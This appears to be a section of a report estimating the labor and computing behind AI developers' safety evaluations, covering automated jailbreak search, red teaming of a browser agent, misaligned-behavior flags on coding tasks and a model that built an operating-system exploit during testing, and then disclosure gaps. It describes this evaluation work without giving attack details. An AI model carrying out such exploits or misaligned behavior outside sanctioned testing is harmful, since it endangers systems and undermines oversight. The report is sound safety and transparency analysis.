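Software now does evaluation that would otherwise take people a great deal of time. The 700,000 GPU hours OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1.05 million at the price assumed earlier. The same money would buy about 13,600 hours from red teamers at Mercor's midpoint rate of $77 an hour. That is 7.6 person-years, almost four times the labor in Apollo's pilot.

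This comparison measures spending rather than usefulness. Adding the 7.6 person-years to the in-house side would lower the middle estimate of the outside share from 18.6% to 17.5%. The share would fall further if the calculation included all the computing developers use for evaluation, because they own or rent most of it themselves.

Computing figures are also hard to compare between models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for one measured part of its automated red teaming. That figure covers only the computing used by Astra itself, not by the models that attacked it. OpenAI also says newer attackers such as GPT-Red use computing more efficiently. The drop from 700,000 to 200,000 GPU hours therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less.

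Developers can also evaluate a new model on tasks people have already given an older one. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply and used software to label the new replies. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. A human panel would struggle to detect such a small change because it would have to read thousands of ordinary replies to find a few bad ones.

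OpenAI did something similar for Astra with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a person spent 10 minutes checking each task, one pass would take 9,000 hours, or five person-years. Software can repeat the check whenever the model changes, although people still have to verify that the labels are right.

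In cybersecurity tests, the model under evaluation does much of the visible work. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and the model solved 86. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra developed a working attack on a protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found. Evaluators still had to prepare the systems and check the results, but their hours would be a poor measure of how much testing took place.

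Small amounts of human work can also shape large automated tests. Google's red-teaming system for the AI agent in its Chrome browser starts with attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce many more. If the researchers are outsiders, counting their hours will understate their contribution to the test. Hour counts also leave out the difference in experience between a newcomer and someone who has tested several earlier models. OpenAI says its private red-teaming organizations build up knowledge of its policies and safeguards over repeated launches, so an hour of their work may now achieve more than it did in 2023.

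Counting findings instead of hours would create a different problem, because it would leave out failed attacks. The four private organizations that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, so their work would add nothing to the count. But a failed attack by skilled people is evidence that the safeguards are strong. The strength of that evidence depends on how long they tried, which OpenAI's account of their work doesn't specify.

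### What developers decline to disclose

The gaps in disclosure extend well beyond system cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and Meta 29.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, although a company competing to build the most capable model may have more secrets to protect.

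The entries for OpenAI's o3 model are missing information about labor, even though OpenAI prepared its own submission and had a chance to answer each question.

| Information requested | Result for OpenAI's o3 | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount by team | Not disclosed | In-house labor |
| Main sources of new human-made data | Not disclosed | Which vendors supply labor |
| Instructions to data workers | Not disclosed | Whether the work is training or evaluation |
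| Data workers' pay, location and protections | Not disclosed | Hours, if total spending were also known |
| Cost of building the model | Not disclosed | Spending on staff and data |
| Computing used by each team | Not disclosed | The scale of automated testing |
| Outside evaluators' terms and payments | Evaluators named, but no terms or payments | Which outside labor the developer pays for |

OpenAI has since published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, which fill part of the last gap. The other items could reveal more to competitors. For example, a list of vendors and their instructions might show what OpenAI wants its next model to do. But a competitor would probably gain little from a rounded total of the hours outsiders spent testing a model already on sale.

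The index wouldn't necessarily reveal that total even if every company scored well on evaluation. One indicator covers statistics on all the parties a developer has contracted to assess risks, including the number of independent contractors. OpenAI received the point after naming the US and UK government institutes, without giving a number of contractors. Another indicator covers the names of outside evaluators, their terms and any payments. Neither covers hours worked, so a developer could earn both points without disclosing them.
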